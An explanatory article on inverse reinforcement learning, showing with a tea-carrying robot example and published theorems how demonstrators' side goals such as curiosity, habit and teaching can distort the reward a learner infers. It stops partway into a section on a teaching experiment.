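# Reward inference when demonstrators pursue side goals

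## What a learner infers from a demonstration, and what a side goal is

Reward inference means estimating what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Engineers have machines do this for tasks that are easy to perform but hard to specify, such as driving considerately or clearing a table. The standard method assumes that people were doing only the task, apart from some random error. This assumption is often false. Demonstrators may also be curious, bored, or aware of an audience, and the machine can mistake those motives for part of the task.

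Suppose a person carries a cup of tea from the kitchen counter to a table. Nothing blocks the direct path, but the person first walks over to the window and stands there for a moment. A robot has recorded the trip and will have to do the job tomorrow. The person may have gone to the window because the tea has to cool there before anyone drinks it, or because they heard a van outside and wanted to look. The recording is the same in both cases, but the robot should go to the window only if the tea needs to cool.

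The person is the demonstrator and the robot is the learner. Researchers usually describe such a scene as a Markov decision process. Its states are the possible situations (where the person stands, where the cup is), and its actions are the things the person can do in each state, such as stepping left or putting the cup down. A transition rule, often called the dynamics, gives the state that follows each action, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. The reward is a number attached to what happens, such as plus ten for a cup on the table and minus one for every step. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. The task reward is the reward that defines the job the learner is meant to learn.

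Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

### Copying the walk or inferring the reward

A learner can also copy the demonstrator's policy directly, without inferring a reward. In this approach, called imitation learning, if the person turned left at a certain spot, the learner turns left there too. It reproduces the detour without explaining it. IRL provides a possible explanation, but how much that explanation matters depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when IRL is only a means to imitation, the inferred preferences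 need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with imitation. They do need to be the real ones if the aim is to learn what the demonstrator intended.

The usual argument for inferring a reward rather than copying a policy is that rewards transfer better. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a copied policy is tied to the setting where it was learned, while a reward can in principle be used in a setting with different dynamics. IRL also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted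 to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

But a mistaken reward can also transfer to new settings. In the original kitchen, a robot that wrongly values the window does what the person did and wastes a few steps. In an office where the nearest window is at the far end of a corridor, the same robot may carry the tea all the way there. The wrong reward gives it a goal to pursue in the new building, where a copied route would not fit.

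Skalse and Abate formalise this worry. Under the standard models of the demonstrator, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They show that this ambiguity does no harm while the learner stays in the environment where it learned, but that even a small change in the dynamics removes any guarantee. Their example is a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands the walker right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function rewards steps to the right. Another penalises landing directly to the right but compensates with a large reward for the diagonal slips. On the slippery grid both average out to the same incentives, so no amount of observation there can distinguish them. If the floor stops being slippery, the first sends the walker right and the second sends it left. This is a worst case, and it arises with a demonstrator who has no side goals.

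Rawat and Rust give more practical cases. A car whose reward mixes up drivers' preferences with the way city traffic behaves may do well in the city and fail on rural roads. In a simulation they cite, a four-legged "ant" robot trained by imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs, while a method designed to learn a portable reward let the robot develop a new crawling gait. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider demonstrations from a closed test track and deployment on city streets. Errors in the reward estimated on the track affect the control problem in the city, and Hao and colleagues reduce this effect by solving both problems jointly. However, they still assume that the demonstrator acts near-optimally for the reward the two settings share, so a driver's fondness for the scenic bend would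 presumably remain in the estimated reward.

Accurate predictions on the recorded data are weak evidence that a learner has inferred the right reward. In a post on IRL with wrong models of people, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

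### The Boltzmann model and the posterior over rewards

To get from behaviour to reward, a learner needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how people with a given reward act. "They always take the best action" is too strict, since a single stumble would then rule out the true reward. The common replacement is the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator picks better actions exponentially more often:

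P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The left side is the probability that a demonstrator with reward function R takes action a in state s. Q(s, a), the value of that action, is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking a in s and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in s, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the optimal one. If one action is worth one point more than another, the demonstrator takes it about 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and about 20 times as often at β = 3.

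The model is old but still used. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies it to whole trajectories, with the reward written as a weighted sum of scene features. Most Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to choose β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Bayes' rule then turns the model around. This is the form that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use for an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task:

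P(R | j) = P(j | R) · P(R) / Σ P(j | R′) · P(R′)

Here j is the trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions. P(R) is the prior, the learner's belief in reward R before it saw anything. P(j | R) is the probability of the trajectory if R is the true reward. If the environment is deterministic, this is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of each action. The sum runs over every reward R′ that the learner considers. P(R | j) is the posterior, how much the learner should believe in R after watching.

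Suppose the robot has two candidate reward functions for the cup. One rewards only tea on the table, and the other also rewards passing the window. Under the table-only reward, every step towards the window is an error, and the probabilities of several errors in a row multiply to a very small number, whereas the same steps are ordinary under the window reward. The posterior therefore moves towards the window reward, at a rate calculated in the next section. The arithmetic is correct, but neither candidate describes a person who wants tea on the table and also heard a van. This kind of mismatch between the learner's model of the demonstrator and how the demonstrator behaves is called misspecification.

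### Side goals

A side goal is anything that systematically influences a demonstration but is not part of the task. Whether something is a side goal therefore depends on the task, and a learner cannot determine it from the movement alone. If the household wants a robot that brings tea and checks the plants on the windowsill on the way, the visit to the window is part of the task reward.

Curiosity is the easiest side goal to formalize. *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity* (2020) describes a design from 2017 in which an artificial agent earns extra reward where it is uncertain what its action will lead to. This makes curiosity an intrinsic motivation, which rewards an activity apart from its outcome in the task. On this definition, curiosity should also wear off. Once the person has seen the van, they have less reason to look out the window and may take the next cup straight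 to the table.

Boredom can produce the same detour for nearly the opposite reason. Someone carrying the thirtieth cup of the morning may go by the window because any change is welcome, and these detours become more likely as the session goes on. Showing off depends on an audience, so the person carries the cup past colleagues at the window, balancing it on one hand.

Teaching is a side goal directed at the learner. Ho and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook working alone is as efficient as safety allows, but a cook in front of a novice may make a show of washing their hands after touching the raw meat, to show the novice that it must not touch other food. Similarly, a person who wants to teach the robot that the rug is off limits might walk all the way round its edge. Teaching is a distinct kind of behaviour, studied in its own experiments, and it is the only side goal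 that can make a demonstration more informative about the task.

The remaining possibility is habit. Perhaps the table stood by the window until last month and the person still walks there automatically. Habit guides behaviour as reliably as the others, but without an aim. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by testing what happens when the outcome loses its value. Goal-directed behaviour typically changes, while habits are inflexible and can persist, as *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) explains. According to *Differential influence of habit components on compulsive and problematic reward-seeking behavior*, the stimulus itself comes to trigger the response, whatever the outcome is now worth. If the curtain were drawn, a curious person would stop going to the window, but a habitual one would keep going.

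This makes habit awkward for reward inference. A model can treat curiosity, showing off, teaching and boredom as things the demonstrator wants in addition to the task, but a habit links a cue to an action with no current want behind it. A learner can still find a reward that fits the habit, though it would not be one the demonstrator holds. Rawat and Rust note that setting the reward equal to the logarithm of the observed action probabilities reproduces any behaviour perfectly.

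Some studies attribute a third to a half of human behaviour to habit, according to *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. It is hard to tell how reliable such figures are, because habits are not sharply separated from other behaviour. *Bad habits–good goals?* places individual responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control, and adds that habits are difficult to induce in people in the laboratory.

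### Slips, false beliefs and lack of skill

Demonstrations also go off course because of random slips, which the Boltzmann model was designed to handle. A person who stumbles left on one trip may stumble right on the next, so these errors largely cancel over many trips. But side goals push behavior in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur, so their effects don't cancel.

Lowering β, so that the learner expects more error, helps only up to a point. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) used simulated people with systematic biases to compare a fixed β of 1, a β fitted to the person, and a learner that knew the true bias. Fitting β helped, but the fitted Boltzmann model could not always capture the biased behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a simple example in which a short-sighted walker in a grid sees only the nearer of two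 rewards and takes it. A learner with the Boltzmann model concludes that the far reward cannot have been much better. In those simulations, assuming the wrong kind of demonstrator harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if the Boltzmann model fails to explain people's behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from that behaviour.

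False beliefs also cause systematic deviations, but a person who holds them may be pursuing only the task. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge would infer that they like walking. People can also be wrong about how their actions work. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who seem to control a system poorly but act close to optimally given their own idea of how it responds. Standard IRL learns incorrect rewards from them. Correcting the false belief should remove the deviation, whereas telling a curious person the facts about the window will not always do so.

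Lack of skill is a separate problem, in which the demonstrator wants the right thing and knows roughly how the world works but cannot yet do the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies inference from beginners, who tend to improve, and notes that earlier methods for suboptimal people assume the person's policy stays fixed.

A side goal is sometimes hard to distinguish from a flaw in the demonstrator's planning. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days of watching her relax, a learner that assumes noisy optimality infers with very high confidence that she does not care about the work. Her delay probably reflects both a side goal of relaxing and a flaw in how she weighs today against tomorrow, but her record of idle days would look the same under either explanation.

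### What a designer can do about side goals

A designer can treat side goals as noise. The designer keeps the Boltzmann model, perhaps with a lower β, and relies on having enough demonstrations to outweigh the occasional visit to the window.

Another approach is to model side goals by adding the motive to the explanations the learner weighs. For the cup, the candidates would include "wants tea on the table and is curious about the street". Work on other systematic deviations suggests what this requires. Reddy and colleagues first estimate a person's beliefs about the controls from tasks whose reward is already known, and only then infer what the person wants in a new task. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the bias, but has to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar environments and is close to optimal. Without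 assuming near-optimality, the learner can't distinguish a person who pursues a reward from one who perfectly minimises its opposite.

The designer can also collect and filter data so that side goals matter less, for example by asking for the trip again with the curtain drawn or dropping the recordings in which the person stops to look out. Villin and colleagues choose the settings in which the expert demonstrates. They needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against, but their demonstrator had no side goals. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) begins with demonstrations, which it treats as informative but noisy, and then asks people to compare pairs of trajectories. A designer can combine these measures, and a learner that models curiosity may still need the trip with the curtain drawn to tell curiosity from habit.

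## What theory says about separating a side goal from the task

To keep a side goal out of the task reward, a learner needs a model of the demonstrator in which both can appear. The simplest one adds them:

R_total(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + R_side(s, a)

The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model for the total reward, R_task plus R_side, and the learner has to recover R_task alone. For the curious tea carrier, R_side might be four points for passing the window, while R_task includes only a reward for having the cup on the table and a penalty for walking. Some side goals need a richer state. A show-off gets the side reward only when somebody is watching, so the state must include whether anyone is watching. A teacher's side reward depends on what the pupil has yet to learn, so the state must also include the pupil's beliefs. Habit is modeled as an artificial bonus for the customary action.

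Economists interpret the Boltzmann model in a way that helps distinguish noise from side goals. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but the analyst sees only part of what the person sees. The unseen part adds a random shock to each option's payoff, and if the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. An odd sound in the street on one trip is such a shock. A lasting interest in the street is also missing from the recording, but it adds to the payoff of the same option on every trip, contrary to the model's assumption that each trip's shocks are drawn afresh.

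### The window calculation

Suppose the direct route costs 1 point, the detour by the window costs 3, and the temperature is 1 (temperature is one divided by β, so β is 1 too). Treat each trip as a single choice between the two routes, and write w for the points the person gets from passing the window, whatever the motive. The Boltzmann model then gives

odds of a detour = exp(w − 3) / exp(−1) = exp(w − 2)

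Someone with w = 0 makes the detour on 12% of trips, always by error. At w = 2, the window exactly offsets the extra walk, so the person takes each route equally often. At w = 4, they make the detour on 88% of trips.

The recording shows 7 detours in 10 trips. A literal learner, which assumes that the person is only doing the task, compares a task reward that gives 0 points for passing the window with one that gives 4. Each detour is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under "4 points", and each direct trip is e² times as probable under "0 points". The three direct trips cancel three of the seven detours, leaving four factors of e². If the learner started with no preference, it now favours "4 points" by e⁸ to 1, or about 2,981 to 1.

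More trips of the same kind make this worse. At the same rate of detours, 100 trips would give odds of e^80, a 35-digit number. Halving β halves the exponent, so the first ten trips give odds of only 55 to 1, but a hundred trips still give e^40. A learner that can choose any value of w has the same problem. Its best estimate is 2 + ln(detours / direct trips), which is 2.85 here. As trips accumulate, the estimate settles at 0 for a person who makes the detour only by mistake, because the model already accounts for a 12% rate of mistaken detours. For a person with four points' worth of curiosity, it settles at 4. More data reduces the uncertainty in both cases but does not correct the error in the second.

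Suppose the learner also considers a curiosity bonus of 4. "Task 4, bonus 0" and "task 0, bonus 4" both make w equal to 4, so they give every possible recording of such trips the same probability. However many trips the learner watches, its relative confidence in the two stays where it started. The ten trips are evidence against the other two combinations. A person with neither reason would rarely go to the window, and a person with both would go on 99.8% of trips, so three direct trips would be very unlikely.

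The learner can tell the two explanations apart if the bonus changes. Suppose it sees five later trips, all direct, made after the view has become familiar and the curiosity bonus has gone. Each direct trip has a probability of 88% under "task 0" and 12% under "task 4", so the five together favour "task 0", the curiosity explanation, by e^10, or about 22,026 to 1.

| Task points | Curiosity bonus | Chance of a detour at first | Chance once the bonus has gone | How far behind the best explanation after all 15 trips |
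|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% | best |
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 2,981 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 22,026 to 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 99.8% | 88% | about a billion to 1 |

A literal learner, confined to the two middle rows, would now also prefer "0 points", by about 7 to 1, but only because direct trips happen to outnumber detours by eight to seven. With a few more early trips in the recording, it would still be wrong.

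The five later trips are decisive because the learner assumes that the bonus has gone. If it assumes that half the bonus remains, the same trips favour curiosity by about 1,300 to 1, and if it assumes that curiosity never fades, they favour neither explanation. More generally, comparing early with late trips shows how much the side reward changed, since R_task is the same in both and cancels out, but not how much side reward is left. If one point of the curiosity bonus for the window never wears off, a learner that assumes the bonus is zero will add that point to the task reward. The learner therefore needs at least one situation where the side reward is known, preferably to be zero.

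### What would expose each motive

If the side goal is curiosity, the obvious factor to vary is the demonstrator's familiarity with the route. Early trips should contain more detours than late ones, and detours should return when there is a new view. Habit should instead start weak and strengthen with repetition.

Teaching and showing off both depend on an audience, so detours made for either reason should stop when the person travels alone. To tell the two apart, the designer could choose an audience that already knows the job, which removes the reason to teach but not the reason to show off. Boredom should grow with monotony, so if it causes the detours, a break should reduce them. A bored person wants a change more than a particular view, so their detours might also vary in direction, whereas a curious person keeps going to the same window.

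These patterns are plausible assumptions, but the additive formula doesn't imply them, and each needs evidence from experiments on people. Some curiosity may not fade, for example if the street offers something new every morning. A learner that assumes it fades would then attribute it to the task with high confidence. The learner also has to assume that the task stayed the same, but the later trips may have been direct because the kitchen had become cold enough for the tea to cool anywhere.

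One motive can also replace another without changing behavior. Suppose the carrier first goes to the window out of curiosity, and the curiosity bonus falls from 4 to 0 as the pull of habit rises from 0 to 4. Their total stays constant, so the detour rate stays at 88% and the record looks exactly like that of a person whose task includes the window. Serving iced tea would distinguish the two people, because it removes the reason to cool the cup but leaves the habit in place. Drawing the curtain would not, because the habitual walker and the person who needs the cool air by the glass would both still go to the window.

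### The impossibility argument

So far the learner has assumed a decision rule for the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the demonstrator's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the demonstrator's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

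Their first theorem shows that a demonstrator's policy π, by itself, rules out no reward function. The proof takes one line, because any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that follows π whatever the reward. They add, from earlier work on corrupted rewards, that whatever policy a machine then adopts, under some reward function its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations, and most of the paper is about why this fails. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But some useless pairs are hardly more complex than π. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that follows π regardless of the reward.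 Another gives one point for whatever the person in fact does and uses a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

A preference for simplicity also can't determine the sign of the reward, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few characters to the program. It therefore can't distinguish a person who wants tea on the table from one who hates it there but always acts against that preference.

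The last step is the claim that the explanation we would call sensible is more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but label it a conjecture. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of every bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, but cultures differ on this, and a person may change their mind about it after hearing an argument. Much of the information in a sensible explanation therefore comes from whoever judges the behaviour, not from the behaviour itself.

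The additive model has a similar problem, even with the planner fixed, because any task reward is consistent with R_total if R_side is defined as R_total minus R_task. Simplicity is again a poor guide, since it would favour either a side reward of zero, which is what the literal learner assumes, or a task reward of zero, which leaves the person with no task.

How much this should worry a designer depends on what the designer will assume. The theorem covers a learner that knows behaviour perfectly but assumes nothing about planners. It still applies if the learner also sees trips made with the curtain closed, because "go to the window only if the curtain is open, whatever the reward" is also a planner. Those trips help only a learner that has already excluded such rules. The complexity results also depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a sufficiently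 contrived language the sensible pair could have the shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and leave open which ones a machine needs. They could include "curiosity fades" and "people do not systematically act against their own goals". Asking the demonstrator solves less of the problem than it might seem, because people's reports of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

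### When different environments identify the reward

With the planner fixed, the question of how much the behaviour determines has exact answers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Specialists call this entropy regularisation, and it leads to a policy of the Boltzmann type. They prove that in a single environment the learner may choose any function v over the states, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy and have v as its value function:

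R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v(s) is the total reward the agent expects from state s onwards, λ is the weight on randomness, γ is the discount on later rewards, and T gives the probability of each next state s′. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n rewards undetermined. In one kitchen, the learner can't tell whether the carrier enjoys the spot by the window or values it as a step towards something later.

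A second environment with different dynamics, or a second agent with a different discount rate, gives another equation of this kind for the same reward. Equating the two expressions for the reward at every state and action gives n × k equations in 2n unknowns, the values of the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, a condition Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which affects no decision. The proof assumes that both agents share one reward and act optimally in the regularised sense, and that the learner knows their policies and the dynamics exactly. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can choose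 the environments freely. The number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the value-distinguishing condition into a check that a designer can run. The designer stacks the transition matrices of the two environments into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. They generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, two different levels of slipperiness were enough to identify the reward up to a constant, and so were two different discount rates.

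Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of demonstrators is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, which is common. For example, a person who likes seeing vans in the traffic outside behaves just like one who doesn't care, because neither can affect the traffic. This part of the ambiguity is harmless, and a designer may not need to identify the reward fully. In a grid with shifting wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward, but demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for new patterns.

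Restricting the form of the reward can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. When the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three given quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the weights became exactly identifiable. This works only if the list of quantities is right. In the tea example, it would not separate the task from curiosity, because both reward passing the window and the learner would recover a single weight for that quantity.

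All of these theorems identify the total reward and assume that it is the same in every environment. A carrier who is curious in both kitchens satisfies that assumption, so the learner will recover the sum of the tea and curiosity rewards as precisely as one likes. If the side goal differs between kitchens, the assumption fails, but the learner may be able to detect this. In Cao and colleagues' result, either exactly one reward (up to a constant) fits both agents or none does. Finding none would suggest that something besides the dynamics had changed, although with real data the learner would still have to rule out ordinary estimation error.

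Another approach is to vary the demonstrators. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat several experts on the same task as draws from a population, each with preferences and biases that affect the solution. Their learner estimates the population and the individuals together, and they name the study of intrinsic motivation as a possible use. However, what the experts share can include side goals as well as the task. Suppose each person's total reward for the window is the task points plus a personal bonus. The average over people is then the task points plus the average bonus. If everyone likes looking at the street, the average bonus is positive and becomes part of the shared reward. The side goals cancel only if the personal bonuses average to zero.

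### Separating self-interest from altruism

For one side goal there is a theorem that does split the sum. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider people who work in groups and care to some degree about how the others fare. In a group of n, the reward that drives person i is

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other members' own rewards)

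Here r_i is the person's own reward. The altruism level λ_i (unrelated to the λ above) is zero for a purely selfish person, positive for a helpful one and negative for a spiteful one. This is the additive model with a side reward of known form and unknown size.

A learner that sees only one group can't determine each person's own reward, even if it knows how altruistic everyone is. Seeing the same people in other groups resolves this ambiguity. Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague. She may like passing onions, or she may want the colleague's soup to succeed. If she next works with someone who has no use for onions, she would have a reason to keep passing them only if she likes doing it.

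In the theorem, there are n + 1 people, and the learner observes each of them in two different groups. The learner can recover the altruism levels exactly, and each person's own reward up to a constant, if and only if a rank condition like that of Rolland and colleagues holds for each person's pair of groups. The reasoning is the same as in the onion example. A wrong guess about the cook's altruism would need a compensating error in the estimate of her own reward, and the error that compensates in one group does not compensate in the other.

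The assumptions are strong. The members know one another's rewards, each is equally altruistic towards everyone, and each person's own reward depends only on the state and that person's own actions. They play an equilibrium in which each makes Boltzmann choices in response to the others. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, of whom two worked at a time, Villin and Dimitrakakis compared learning from one pair with learning from all three pairs, using 1,000 recordings in both cases. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in altruism fell from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. The benefit varied by method. In random three-player games, a method that models equilibrium play directly did nearly as well with a single group (an altruism error of 0.059 against 0.040), perhaps because the simulated players were in equilibrium.

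Changing partners separates the side goal from the task because it changes the side reward in a known way and leaves the demonstrator's own reward unchanged. In principle, the signatures listed earlier could be used the same way for other motives, by varying familiarity or the audience instead of the partner. But the theorem covers only altruism, and it assumes that the motive stays equally strong when the partner changes. That assumption is less plausible for other motives, since someone may well show off for a boss but not for a brother.

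### How far a wrong model corrupts the reward

If the designer leaves the side goal out of the model, the damage depends on how the demonstrator's behaviour departs from what the model assumes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determined exactly which departures are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model learns the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes the truly best actions most often in every state. The other actions can have any lower probability above zero.

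If the carrier goes to the window on 3 trips in 10, the literal learner estimates that the window is worth 1.15 points. That is wrong, since the task gives no points for the window, but the robot still takes the direct route because the detour loses 2 points. At 7 trips in 10, the estimate is 2.85 and the robot makes the detour. So an occasional side goal does not change the robot's route in this kitchen, but it would in a kitchen where the detour loses only 1 point, because the robot values the window at 1.15.

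The theorem is also stricter than the example suggests, because the condition must hold for every task reward the person might have. A curiosity bonus of half a point violates it. If the task gives someone 1.8 points for the window, they should go straight to the table, but the bonus raises the total to 2.3 and makes the detour the more frequent choice. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, while a learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

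These results treat a reward as either right or wrong. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong it is, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 is the maximum. They prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can come with an error close to the maximum. The proof assumes that the reward can be any function of a given overall size. They also prove that even a tiny mistake about the discount rate or the dynamics removes any guarantee that the error is below 0.5.

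The window example shows how this can happen. At w = 1.9 the person makes the detour on 47.5% of trips, and at w = 2.1 on 52.5%. The behaviour barely changes, but the preferred route is reversed. Because the scale doesn't measure the strength of a preference, the error is as large as it can be, even though a robot that chooses the wrong route loses only a tenth of a point per trip. The theorems show that some reward functions produce a large error, but not that typical ones do. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid some of the bad cases, provided the set still includes the true reward.

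Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, then for any set of recordings there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but still leads the learner to a very wrong reward. The proof constructs this demonstrator by distorting behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice.

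Hong and colleagues' positive theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by a constant times the error in the model of the demonstrator, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far two probability distributions differ). The theorem requires a unique best-fitting reward and strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes the person less inclined towards it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. They also report that small model errors did not cause large reward errors in their tests on grids and a lunar-landing game, including tests with human data.

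The bound is useful when the side goal is weak. A curiosity bonus of 0.5 points raises the detour rate from 12% to 18%, a divergence of about 0.017, and the squared error in the learner's estimate is 0.25. With a bonus of 4 points, the divergence is about 1.5 and the squared error is 16. The theorem still applies with the larger bonus, but the bound is proportional to the model error, so it allows a large error in the estimate.

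Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is the wrong measure, and that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward. The first objection explains much of the disagreement. Estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 for the window are very close by Hong and colleagues' measure and as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's. Which measure is more useful depends on how often the robot will face close calls between routes in the next building. If it will face many, the direction of its preference matters a great deal, but if most choices are clear, an error of 0.2 will rarely affect its route.

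*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses transfer when the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, so that the behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then does about as well under new dynamics as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual estimation error. The result excludes demonstrators who never vary their choices, because the learner needs that variation to identify the reward. A weak side goal fits the description of a slight mistake, so the robot would be about as good as a slightly distracted person. But a person may lose interest in the window after a few days in the new building, and the robot would still get extra reward for it.

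## Experiments on people who demonstrate in order to teach

Unlike someone who is merely curious, a teacher chooses a route for its effect on the observer, so a model of teaching has to include the observer's beliefs. Ho and colleagues start by modelling a person who is only doing the task, then add an observer who infers the reward from that person's behaviour. Finally, they model a teacher who picks the path that will best move the observer's belief towards the true reward.

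### The doer, the observer and the teacher

The doer follows the Boltzmann model, and P_doing(j | R) is the probability that a doer with reward R takes path j. The observer is a literal learner who starts with every reward function equally likely, so Bayes' rule reduces to

P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′)

The teacher knows the true reward R and favours paths that would make the observer believe in it:

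P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The last sum runs over every path j′ that the teacher considers. The parameter α sets how selective the teacher is. At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random, and at α = 1 the teacher picks each path in proportion to the belief it would produce. As α grows, the teacher picks the most convincing path more and more often.

Suppose the tea carrier stands midway between two tables, each one step forward and one step to the side, and wants the left one. Going left and then forward takes as many steps as going forward and then left, so a doer has no reason to prefer either route. But a step forward could also be the start of a trip to the right table. Say that in 100 trips to the left table, a doer takes each route 48 times and ends up at the wrong table 4 times, 3 of them after stepping forward first. Trips to the right table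 are the mirror image. An observer who sees someone reach the left table should be 98% sure that it was the goal if the person stepped left first (odds of 48 to 1), and 94% sure if the person stepped forward first (48 to 3). A teacher with α = 1 barely favours stepping left first, but a teacher with α = 20 does it on 69% of trips. These numbers are invented, but Ho and colleagues prove that the teacher favours the less ambiguous route in a six-square grid with two goals.

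The formula for the teacher is a Boltzmann choice, with α in place of β, in which the only reward is the logarithm of the observer's belief in the truth. It ignores the teacher's own effort, so a long detour is as good as a short route if it is equally convincing. To keep the calculation manageable, Ho and colleagues set a maximum path length and discard paths that a doer would almost never take. Within those limits, the model predicts that the teacher will loop back and repeat an informative step, provided that stepping back doesn't suggest a different goal.

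### Three possible goals

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move through a small grid with three possible goals, and excluded one person with incomplete data. Everyone first found the reward without help and was told its location from then on. People in the Do group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while those in the Show group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their paths.

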